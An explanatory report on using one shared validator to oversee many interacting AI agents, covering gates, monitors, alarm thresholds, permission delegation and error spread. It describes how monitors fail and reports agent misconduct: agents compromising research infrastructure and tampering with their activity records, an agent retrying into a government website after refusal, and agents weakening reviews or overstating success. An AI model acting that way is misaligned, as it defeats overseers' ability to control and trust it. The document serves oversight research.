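# Overseeing many interacting AI agents with one shared validator

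## What a shared validator is and why numbers make oversight hard

A shared validator is a single mechanism that reviews the conduct of many AI agents and judges whether their work is acceptable. It can be an AI model, a set of rules that a program applies, a team of human reviewers, or layers of these. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human direction. An agent asked to book a flight, for example, may search for seats, fill in the form and pay. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions change the situations the others face.

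An online shop for kitchen goods might run three agents. One answers customers and grants refunds, one sets prices, and one orders stock from suppliers. Each leaves a transcript, which records its messages, reasoning and tool use. The owner uses a single validator to oversee all three. The validator acts as a gate for payments, so no refund or supplier order takes effect until the validator approves it. For everything else it acts as a monitor, which reads the transcript during or after the event and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A gate can stop harm, but it delays every action it checks. A monitor need not delay the agents, but a customer may already have read an insulting email by the time it raises the alarm. When the validator is uncertain about a case, such as a customer who reports a fourth broken blender in a month, it escalates the case, which means passing it to a more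 expensive or more trusted judge, and ultimately to the owner.

Now suppose the stock agent orders too many kettles. The pricing agent has instructions to clear surplus stock, so it cuts the price. Sales jump. The stock agent has instructions to keep up with demand, so it orders more kettles, a new surplus builds up, and the price falls again, until the shop is selling thousands of kettles below cost. Every order was within budget and followed from the sales figures, and every price cut followed from the stock figures. This is a group-level failure: harm that arises from how agents interact and that no single transcript shows. (A rule against selling below cost would have stopped this loop, once somebody had thought to write it.)

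### Three difficulties behind the word "scale"

People who say that oversight does not scale may mean any of three problems. The first is volume, where the agents take more actions than anyone can read, though a competent person could judge any one of them. The second is capability, where the work is too hard for the judge to assess even with more time, as when the shop's owner has to approve a contract under foreign law. The third is interaction, where the harm comes from how the agents' actions combine, as with the kettles, so judging each agent correctly does not prevent it.

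The distinction matters because a fix for one of these problems can be useless against another. Hiring fifty more reviewers helps with volume, but it adds little if none of them can follow the contract. Even an excellent expert will miss the loop between pricing and ordering if they read one transcript at a time.

Research on scalable oversight, the search for ways that weaker or slower judges can reliably supervise more capable systems, began with the problem that human judges can't be consulted often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a designer who knows the right objective, or can at least find it out by asking a human, but for whom frequent asking is impractical. The system then has to extrapolate from a few answers, and may do so badly. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside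 stray cellphones. The people in the office can reliably tell the robot whether they have lost anything, but it can ask them only occasionally.

Six years later, the emphasis had moved to capability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. No system in 2022 was broadly like that, so they simulated the problem by adapting a design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then mark the results. (In this trial, existing answer keys took the experts' place.) Participants who could question an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage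 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with five people and 100 questions for each of two tasks, and the analysis left out one unusually strong participant from each group. They offered it as a proof of concept for the design and listed more ambitious methods to test with it, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive schemes, in which people train AI assistants to help them judge.

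Only one of their two tasks was about missing knowledge, though. The exam questions called for specialist learning that most participants lacked. The reading questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and any educated English speaker could have answered them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants got only five. The reading task therefore posed a problem of volume, even though the study was about capability, and the field still uses the same terms for both. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight partly to the high cost of having humans evaluate AI behaviour frequently, and describes its aim as keeping systems aligned even when they surpass human expertise.

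The robot and the chat assistant, the two starting points above, each involve a single system facing its judges, so neither covers interaction between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems deal with one another. Its *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* warns that oversight mechanisms designed for individual agents may not straightforwardly scale to large populations of interacting ones. The reasons it gives are collusion (agents coordinating in ways their overseers would not accept), cascading failures (one agent's error setting off the next) and abilities that only the group has. Because the document is a call for research proposals, it is good evidence that specialists consider the problem open, but not evidence of how often single-agent methods fail.

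### How many agents there were in 2026

The best public figures on volume come from AI companies' accounts of their own internal use. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and one of its three measures is how well the company oversees its agents' actions. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated check, which Anthropic calls an online monitor and this report calls a gate, examined every action before it took effect. The month's total was more than a billion decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

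People have limited time to read what agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by overseeing whole pipelines of agents, in effect starting to build their own monitors.

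Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. A researcher who watched agents all day, one at a time and in real time, could follow about a third of that. The number of researchers running four or more agents at once, counting the subagents their agents start, was also rising.

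None of these figures measures how much there is to check. An agent running for an hour may change one line or a thousand. The two ratios are also not comparable, because OpenAI's covers its research organisation and Anthropic's covers only interactive agents. Still, it is hard to dispute that agent use is growing faster than the number of staff. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from Anthropic's share-offering documents, that the value of the company's internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That value could rise without any increase in the number of agents. But the company's headcount grew only a little over fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and no plausible rate of hiring could match the growth in usage value.

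The people overseeing the agents also can't spend all day reviewing their work. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tasks by how long each would take a person. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Steering agents takes attention that people could otherwise use to check them. OpenAI is also concerned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

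### A running example

The arithmetic in later sections uses one imaginary deployment. A company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, for a total of 60,000. The base rate, or share of actions that are unacceptable, is one in 10,000, so about six unacceptable actions occur every hour. A human needs five minutes to review one action.

All of these figures are assumptions, picked partly because they make the sums easy. The pace is realistic. On Anthropic's platform, a billion decisions in August, spread over 30,000 agents and 744 hours, comes to about 45 decisions per agent per hour, or roughly 1.3 million an hour in total, some 22 times the load in the example. The base rate of unacceptable actions is much less certain. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's check blocked about one decision in 47,000, but that figure includes acceptable actions the check stopped by mistake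 and leaves out unacceptable ones it let through. The true rate could be higher or lower, and it surely varies with the kind of work.

A reviewer who needs five minutes per action can review 12 an hour. Reviewing every action would therefore take 5,000 reviewers on duty at all hours, or five per agent, and a company with that many reviewers might as well have them do the work instead. Reviewing a small random sample takes far fewer people but is nearly useless for catching individual unacceptable actions. One reviewer would find an unacceptable action about once every 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, while the agents would commit about 5,000 of them in those same hours.

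This calculation covers only the problem of volume, and it assumes that a reviewer can reach the right verdict in five minutes, or at all. The 5,000 reviewers would also have approved the kettles, because each would have seen only one action. Reviewing every action individually does not check how the actions of different agents combine, and a thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, before counting larger groups.

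### Why people want one validator, and why others distrust it

A company with 1,000 agents could give every team its own checker, but one reason to prefer a single validator is that it applies one standard. If ten checkers interpret the refund policy in ten ways, the same claim can fail one check and pass another, and work can shift towards the least strict checker. OpenAI saw a mild, legitimate shift of this kind in August 2026, after it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. Researchers were using the models that remained easy to use, not trying to evade the restrictions. Agents under pressure to finish a task could produce the same pattern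 for worse reasons.

A single validator also keeps a single record. The kettle loop is visible only when the pricing and ordering transcripts are read together, so two separate checkers that each see only one of them can't find it. A single validator is also easier to fix. When the owner discovers a kind of fraud that it misses, one correction covers the next action of all 1,000 agents, and the owner doesn't have to look for versions of the same gap in ten systems.

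The same facts also give reason to distrust a shared validator. Every action has to wait for its check. At 60,000 actions an hour, a validator that breaks down for ten minutes leaves 10,000 actions in the queue, or lets them through unchecked if the owner has decided that the business cannot wait. A central control can also disrupt work when it operates as intended. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure (the Hugging Face incident), OpenAI shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training, and later restored it with heavier restrictions. The service held a similar central position, though it was not a validator. Having a single point of control let the company act at once, but training activity then dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their ways of working.

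A wrong verdict is worse than a slow one, because a shared validator that misjudges some type of action misjudges it for every agent. An agent that stumbles on a phrasing that gets bad work approved has found a flaw in just one checker if there are ten independent ones, but in the only checker if the validator is shared. If the agents can exchange messages, the phrasing may then spread. Fixing the validator centrally carries a similar risk, because a badly written rule reaches all 1,000 agents as fast as a good one.

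The single record seems the hardest of the three attractions to give up. Several validators can follow a common standard, and an owner can send a correction to ten places with some care, but nobody can see what happened between the agents unless someone brings their transcripts together. A shared record doesn't require a shared validator, so someone worried about a single point of failure can still want the transcripts in one place.

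That option requires someone to have the right to collect the transcripts. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for methods that work when agents act for different principals (people or firms) and an overseer sees only part of what goes on, and it allows that central mechanisms may be undesirable or infeasible in some cases. The kitchen shop is already close to such a case, because its stock agent may buy from a sales agent that belongs to the kettle supplier. The supplier has little reason to share its transcripts with a customer's validator.

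## Setting the rules and placing the validator among the agents

A validator compares what an agent did with what it was allowed to do, so someone has to define what is allowed first. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 on an OpenAI agent assigned to collect publicly available data on medical spending. When one route to the data failed, the agent tried another and ended up inside the Australian Medicare website. The second attempt was a breach if the task covered only data that the site gives out freely, but it was diligent work if the task was to get the figures. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper, "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." He also said that a refusal followed by a fresh attempt should have counted as a red flag.

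### Why a vague mandate makes verdicts arbitrary

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a smaller case that shows the difficulty more clearly. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies may sit on the user's computer or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

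One validator could approve this because the user asked for a clean-up, and deleting old branches is a clean-up. Another could block it because the user may have meant only the local copies, and a deletion on the server could destroy a colleague's work. Both would have the same transcript, and nothing in it would settle the matter, so the verdict would depend on the validator's own leanings, and a new version might reverse it. If the user had written "delete the branches on my computer whose changes are already in the main version", there would have been little to interpret.

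Anthropic fills the gap by treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so auto mode blocks the deletion. This default makes verdicts more consistent, but it can't recover what the user meant, and applying it still takes judgement. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the gate let through about nine, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For example, it read a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A clearer instruction might have prevented these errors, but a better danger detector would not have.

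Some rules need no interpretation. A program can refuse every payment above $500, or every change outside one folder, and it will give the same answer each time. The software developer Simon Willison objected to auto mode in March 2026 because it doesn't have this consistency. He also pointed to Anthropic's own warning in its documentation that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. He preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on files and network access. But if an agent may delete things in a folder, a sandbox can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, and Anthropic adds that each new capability requires more configuration. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' permissions, similarly notes that limiting access to resources is easier than limiting everything an agent might do. An owner can therefore use fixed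 limits wherever a rule can be written that way, and leave the rest to the model's judgement.

### What passes on when one agent creates another

When one agent starts another, it has to pass on permissions along with the work. Under the exact rule in *Bounded Agents* (2026), each new agent gets the overlap between the scope of whoever started it and the scope that its own role allows. In symbols, S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ), where p₀ is the human at the start of the chain, S is a scope and ⊓ is the overlap. The surrounding software computes the overlap, so the agents don't decide it.

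Suppose the owner of the kitchen shop lets the stock agent read the price lists of three approved suppliers and order up to $5,000 of goods a week. The stock agent starts a helper to compare prices, a role that allows reading any price list on the web but no purchases. The helper may read only the three approved lists, and it can't buy anything.

The same paper attaches a budget with six ceilings: how many further handovers may follow, how much total damage the actions could do, how many irreversible effects they may have, how sensitive the data may be, how far the agent may combine different domains, and how much computing it may use. The ceilings can fall along the chain but never rise. This rule alone does not limit what several chains do in total. If the stock agent starts ten buying helpers and gives each its own $5,000 limit, no helper exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can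 spend $50,000. Preventing this requires a running total across all the helpers. *Bounded Agents* has the infrastructure record earlier actions in the session and consult that record on every new proposal.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it "authority drift" when such controls fail and the permission at the end of the chain is broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the user granted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and would reserve standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible effects. It also notes that an agent may do its own job well but judge poorly whether to trust another agent. In that case an external verifier could approve the transfer, which is a natural task for a shared validator.

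Cryptography can enforce the narrowing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that a holder can restrict further but cannot widen. But choosing the starting scope may still depend on a model that reads the user's request. If that model took "clean up old branches" to include the server, the credentials would pass that mistake on to every helper. *Authorization Architectures* treats this step, turning a plain-language task into a permission that software can enforce, as the unsolved part of the problem.

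A subagent's transcript can also make an unauthorised task look authorised. Its instructions come from the agent that started it but appear where a user's message would, so a validator that reads only this transcript can mistake them for the user's. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, while the gate can still tell that an agent chose it. When the subagent finishes, the gate reviews its full history of actions, since a web page or file may have hijacked it along the way. The first check can refuse the task, but the second only attaches a warning to the results.

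All of this assumes an owner with authority over the whole chain. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by who has that authority: one organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on rules for a shared environment, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists. The shop's own three agents belong in the first group. The shop can also limit what its stock agent may promise a supplier, but it cannot limit the supplier's sales agent unless the two firms agree on rules.

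### Choosing between a gate and a monitor

In the running example, each agent acts once a minute. An automated gate that takes three seconds per action would slow an agent from 60 actions an hour to about 57. A human who takes five minutes per action would slow it to ten, even if a reviewer were always free. Queues would slow it further, and avoiding them requires enough review capacity. A monitor that takes five minutes to check an action would not slow the agent, but the agent would take five more actions before the alarm. This delay hardly matters if the agent misfiled a note, but it does if the agent paid a fraudster.

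The choice depends mostly on whether somebody can undo the action. Auto mode allows file reads and searches without calling the model. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because people can review them afterwards in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and new subagents go to the gate unless a narrow rule already allows them. Edits can still do damage, and being able to reverse one helps only if somebody notices that it was bad, so it makes sense to have a monitor check them.

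A gate's mistakes do less harm when the agent can carry on after a refusal. Auto mode returns the reason for a block, with an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the restriction. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and turns to the human. This is in some tension with Arora's red flag, since an agent that tries something else after a refusal is following auto mode's instructions. Whether the new attempt is a safer path or a workaround depends on what the agent was allowed to do, so the vague mandate is a problem here too.

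Requiring human approval for every action may be one of the weakest safeguards, though it sounds like the strictest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval request. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They had no projects of their own at stake, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were plainly dangerous, unlike the branch deletion. Still, users approve 97 percent of real requests, so habit probably affects approvals outside the laboratory too. People seem to judge requests better when they receive few of them, and Anthropic still advises users to review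 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A validator that acts as a gate can still miss harmful actions. The Indian Express describes a scheme by METR, a research organisation that studies AI safety, in which one AI system reviews each proposed action and pauses the run for a human when it suspects harm. METR listed four ways this can fail: the action may fall outside the criteria, it may never reach the reviewing system, it may evade detection, or the human may clear it by mistake. Only the failure to detect harm depends on how good the reviewing model is at spotting it.

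### What the validator can read

A validator can draw on six kinds of record, each with its own blind spot.

| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the finished work is acceptable | Hides how the agent got there |
| Tool calls | What the agent did to files, accounts and other systems | May not show why |
| Written reasoning | Plans, sometimes before the agent acts on them | May be incomplete, and may mislead the validator |
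| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) | Possible signs of things the agent does not write down | Requires access to the model, and is hard to interpret |
| Messages between agents | How a claim or a plan spreads | Large in volume, and agents may use channels nobody records |
| Outside logs | Events as recorded by systems the agents cannot edit | Show what happened but seldom the purpose |

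Giving the validator more to read does not always improve its verdicts. Anthropic's gate reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's prose so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the verdict, and it removes the results of tool calls because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. When the developers put both back, the gate got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's wishes. When they left only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen inputs, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the gate can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The gate also can't detect a bad plan that shows in the agent's reasoning but not in its actions, so Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a complement to the gate.

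Logs kept outside the agents' control matter because agents can tamper with their own. According to The Indian Express, the investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to alter their activity records. The validator also needs the agents' messages to detect harm that is visible only across agents.

### What central coordination does to a team's errors

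The validator's place also depends on how the agents pass work to one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, compared five architectures:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides the task and checks the results.
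- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct exchange between the agents.

With nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, this gave 260 configurations across six benchmarks. The benchmarks tested web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Every architecture had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

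The best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to checking, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it enters the combined answer. But these "trace-level" figures are estimates, based on the text of the transcripts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. On the study's task-level measure, the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails, the values are only about 1.1 to 1.3. A team could not have failed 17 times as many tasks, since single agents already failed 53 percent of them on average. Independent teams failed 63 percent, and centralised teams did about as well as single agents.

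The trace-level measure has further weaknesses. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the study records no coordination failures for them, so it is unclear what their 17.2 figure measures. Each architecture also has one fixed value for all six benchmarks, and amplification had no significant effect of its own on success in the statistical analysis. The coordinator divided up the work as well as checking it, so the comparison does not isolate the value of having a checker.

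All of these errors were failures at a task. Agents contradicted themselves, let rounding errors build up, lost track of earlier facts or misread one another. Central coordination helped with some of these errors, reducing omissions of earlier information to 8.3 percent from a baseline between 15.8 and 25.2 percent. The experiment did not test for misalignment, in which an agent pursues a goal its owner would reject, and a coordinator that catches omissions might still miss an agent that is hiding something.

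Teams performed better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. Centralised teams scored 63.1 percent on financial analysis, against 34.9 percent for a single agent, because several agents could examine different aspects of a company in parallel. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. On average across all tasks, teams lowered performance by 0.3 percent.

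Adding more agents did not fix the weaker teams. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine with two Gemini models. The older model did best with seven agents and then declined, while centralised teams of the newer one gained less and less beyond five. One reason is that the number of turns per task grew faster than the number of agents, so under a fixed budget each agent could do less reasoning. Centralised teams already averaged 27.7 turns per task, against 7.2 for a single agent. A team adds little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of the tasks, and this finding held up best in the study's own statistical checks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably pass that mark on many more tasks. The experiment also stopped at nine agents, far fewer than the thousand in the running example. If the pattern holds at that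 size, a shared validator should read the agents' work without joining their conversation.

### How the pattern of connections spreads an error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, offer a way to calculate whether a false claim will spread through a group. They draw the agents as points, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. The model needs two numbers. Beta (β) is the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes it on to a given reader in one round, and delta (δ) is the chance that an agent relying on it drops it in that round. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, then

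sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

where j runs over the agents whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim. The second covers agents that don't yet hold it, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of their sources passes it on.

While few agents hold the claim, the formula multiplies the error each round by about (1 − δ) + βρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. ρ measures how strongly the network feeds a message back into itself. The error grows early on if βρ is greater than δ. ρ is the square root of n for a hub that exchanges messages with n spokes, and n − 1 for a full mesh of n agents, in which every agent reads all the others.

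Take β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3 as an illustration:

| Arrangement | Agents | ρ | βρ | Early change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with 25 spokes | 26 | 5 | 0.25 | Shrinks by 5 percent |
| Hub with 49 spokes | 50 | 7 | 0.35 | Grows by 5 percent |
| Full mesh | 8 | 7 | 0.35 | Grows by 5 percent |

Eight agents that all read one another are thus as prone to early spread as 50 agents around a hub.

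A validator on the message path can change both β and δ. If it stops false claims before anyone reads them, β falls, and if it prompts agents to correct themselves, δ rises. For the hub with 49 spokes, a validator that stopped one false claim in five would lower β to 0.04. That would bring βρ down to 0.28, below 0.3, and the error would die out. The validator doesn't have to catch most false claims in this example, because the network is close to the threshold.

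The networks that Xie and colleagues tested were far from that threshold. Fitting the model to their experiments gave β between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ no higher than 0.025. With the mesh's values (0.37 and 0.025), even two agents that read each other would need a gate that stops more than 93 percent of false claims. In the experiments, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six widely used agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in some setups where one agent was a reviewer.

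The condition, however, detects only feedback. In a strictly one-way chain, where no agent reads anything from further down the line, ρ is zero and the condition never predicts growth. An error can still travel from one end of such a chain to the other, and in the chain-like frameworks it advanced agent by agent. An owner whose agents work in sequence should therefore not take a low ρ as a sign of safety.

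How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two hub-shaped frameworks, a false claim that began at the hub reached every agent, while one that began at a spoke reached 9.7 percent of agents in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. A validator that can't check every message should therefore check the ones leaving the hub. Xie and colleagues built a checking layer with a setting that gives hub messages extra scrutiny. The layer splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns claims that contradict them to the sender. Uncertain claims get a full check if they come from a hub, and otherwise are passed on with a warning label. Across its settings, the layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. However, a shared validator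 that sends its comments to every agent is also a hub, and no such layer checks those comments for mistakes before they reach the agents.

### Why a late correction can make matters worse

Later steps build on earlier ones, so a late correction has more to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at round two of one workflow, the error had contaminated 1.0 rounds of work on average, and by round six it had contaminated 3.9. Itkin (2026) argues in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that a late correction can itself drive a group away from the truth.

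The mechanism is the one that makes people scald themselves in an unfamiliar shower, where they keep turning the tap because the water hasn't yet responded. In its simplest form it is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d),

where x is the agents' error, k is the strength of the correction and d is the number of rounds by which the validator's information is out of date. Suppose the agents overestimate next month's kettle sales by 100, and the validator tells them to remove 80 percent of the error it sees (k = 0.8). With no delay, the error goes from 100 to 20 to 4. With a delay of two rounds, and an error that had stood at 100 for a while, the validator keeps correcting an overestimate that has already gone. The error runs 100, 20, −60, −140, −156, −108, 4, 129, 215. After eight rounds the agents are more than twice as wrong as they were at the start, and the swings keep growing.

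Itkin proves that with a delay of d rounds, where d is at least 1, the error dies away only if k is positive and below 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two and about 0.28 for five, so the correction has to be gentler when the information is older. With no delay, the recurrence is x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t), and the error shrinks when k is between 0 and 2, which matches the formula's value of 2 at d = 0.

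The theorem is exact for this linear model, but it is unclear how closely groups of language models resemble it. Itkin tested six models on eight numerical questions with a correction strength of 0.5. With a lag of five rounds, the agents' average estimate overshot the truth in both directions in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. With no lag, it did so in at most 4 percent. But Itkin computed the correction with a formula outside the models and prompted the agents to follow it, so the experiment mainly shows that agents can pass such swings along. In a more natural test with 400 factual questions, Itkin could not determine whether delay made the agents' errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

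A gate largely avoids the problem, because the agent waits for the verdict and nothing changes in the meantime. The risk comes from a monitor that corrects agents while they are still working. It is smallest when the monitor gives a yes or no on one finished action, and larger when many agents adjust a shared estimate, such as a price or a forecast, in response to the same advice. Such a monitor should recheck the agents' current position before sending a correction, or pause them until the correction arrives.

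## Choosing which work to check and when to raise an alarm

The validator's owner has to decide which actions it examines and how suspicious an action must look before it raises an alarm. The results depend on the base rate of unacceptable actions and three other rates. Coverage is the share of the agents' work that the validator examines. Among the actions it examines, recall is the share of unacceptable ones it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable ones it flags. A validator with 90 percent recall and 10 percent coverage therefore catches 9 percent of all unacceptable actions.

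### Why most alarms are false

In the running example, the agents take 60,000 actions an hour, and six of them are unacceptable. Suppose the validator examines every action, with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate. On average it catches 5.4 of the six. It also flags 1 percent of the 59,994 acceptable actions, or about 600. Fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 605 alarms an hour are real.

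It is easy to read "90 percent recall" as a 90 percent chance that an alarm is real. But recall describes only the six unacceptable actions, and acceptable ones outnumber them by about 10,000 to one. If r is recall, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)].

The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Caught per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
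|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 600 | 0.9% |
| Recall of 100% | 6 | 600 | 1.0% |
| Recall of 50% | 3 | 600 | 0.5% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 5.4 | 60 | 8.3% |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 5.4 | 6 | 47% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 54 | 599 | 8.3% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.54 | 600 | 0.09% |
| Random coverage of 10% | 0.54 | 60 | 0.9% |

Even perfect recall barely changes the last column. The false alarm rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, here about one in 10,000, for half the alarms to be real. Examining a random tenth of the actions reduces the number of alarms but doesn't change the share that are real.

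The base rate also makes some published test scores misleading, because test sets contain far more misconduct than ordinary work does. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and F1 combines precision and recall. One part of the benchmark in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. On such an even split, the validator in the running example would have a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 0.94. On the company's real traffic, it has a precision of 0.9 percent and an F1 of 0.02. The paper therefore avoids F1 and reports recall at a false alarm rate below 10 percent. That is a fairer way to compare monitors, but a 10 percent rate would mean 6,000 false alarms an hour in the running example, so the validator's owner would want to know the recall at a far lower rate.

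Few people have measured the base rate of agent misbehavior in real work, and the rate depends on what they count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of that data, 1.9 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and 1.8 percent contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. If 2 percent of sessions contained misbehavior, a validator with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate per session would be right in about 65 percent of its alarms. An AI judge produced the measured rates and a second model challenged its severe verdicts, so the rates include any mistakes that remained.

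OpenAI's internal monitor produced a much lower figure, fewer than one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 coding trajectories. SecurityBrief reports that the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories over five months and raised about 1,000 such alerts, many of them caused by the company's own deliberate tests. The figure counts only alerts, so it excludes misconduct that the monitor missed. The two sources also define bad behaviour differently, so an owner can't simply use either number.

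### Where to set the threshold

Many validators give each action a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the owner picks. A lower threshold catches more unacceptable actions but produces more false alarms, so the right setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose each alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time, and stopping an unacceptable action saves $5,000. An alarm is then worth raising if it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being real. In the running example, about nine alarms in 1,000 are real, so the alarms save roughly nine times what they cost, even though more than 99 percent are false.

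This holds only if the reviewers recognise the real alarms, which is doubtful when each comes with 111 false ones. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen. The alarms would also occupy about 50 reviewers, a problem the next section discusses. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of gates for agents that carry out security tests, describes the same asymmetry, in which a miss lets a violation happen, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human and adds to their fatigue. It recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and another that raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses. An owner could use the second for payments and the first for everything else.

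A monitor can rank actions well and still have no usable threshold. Researchers often summarise ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose that, out of 100 good actions, ten score higher than every bad action and the other 90 score lower than every bad action. The AUROC is 0.90, which seems good. But an owner who can tolerate only five false alarms must set the threshold above every bad action's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

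Something similar happened in an experiment in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). The monitor read a small agent's internal activations just after the agent received a tool result containing a hostile instruction, and predicted whether the agent would obey. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case. One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other versions had false alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent at thresholds meant to give 10 percent. The 38 cases fell slightly short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance, so the exact rates are uncertain. In two other settings, activation monitors improved detection at low false alarm rates.

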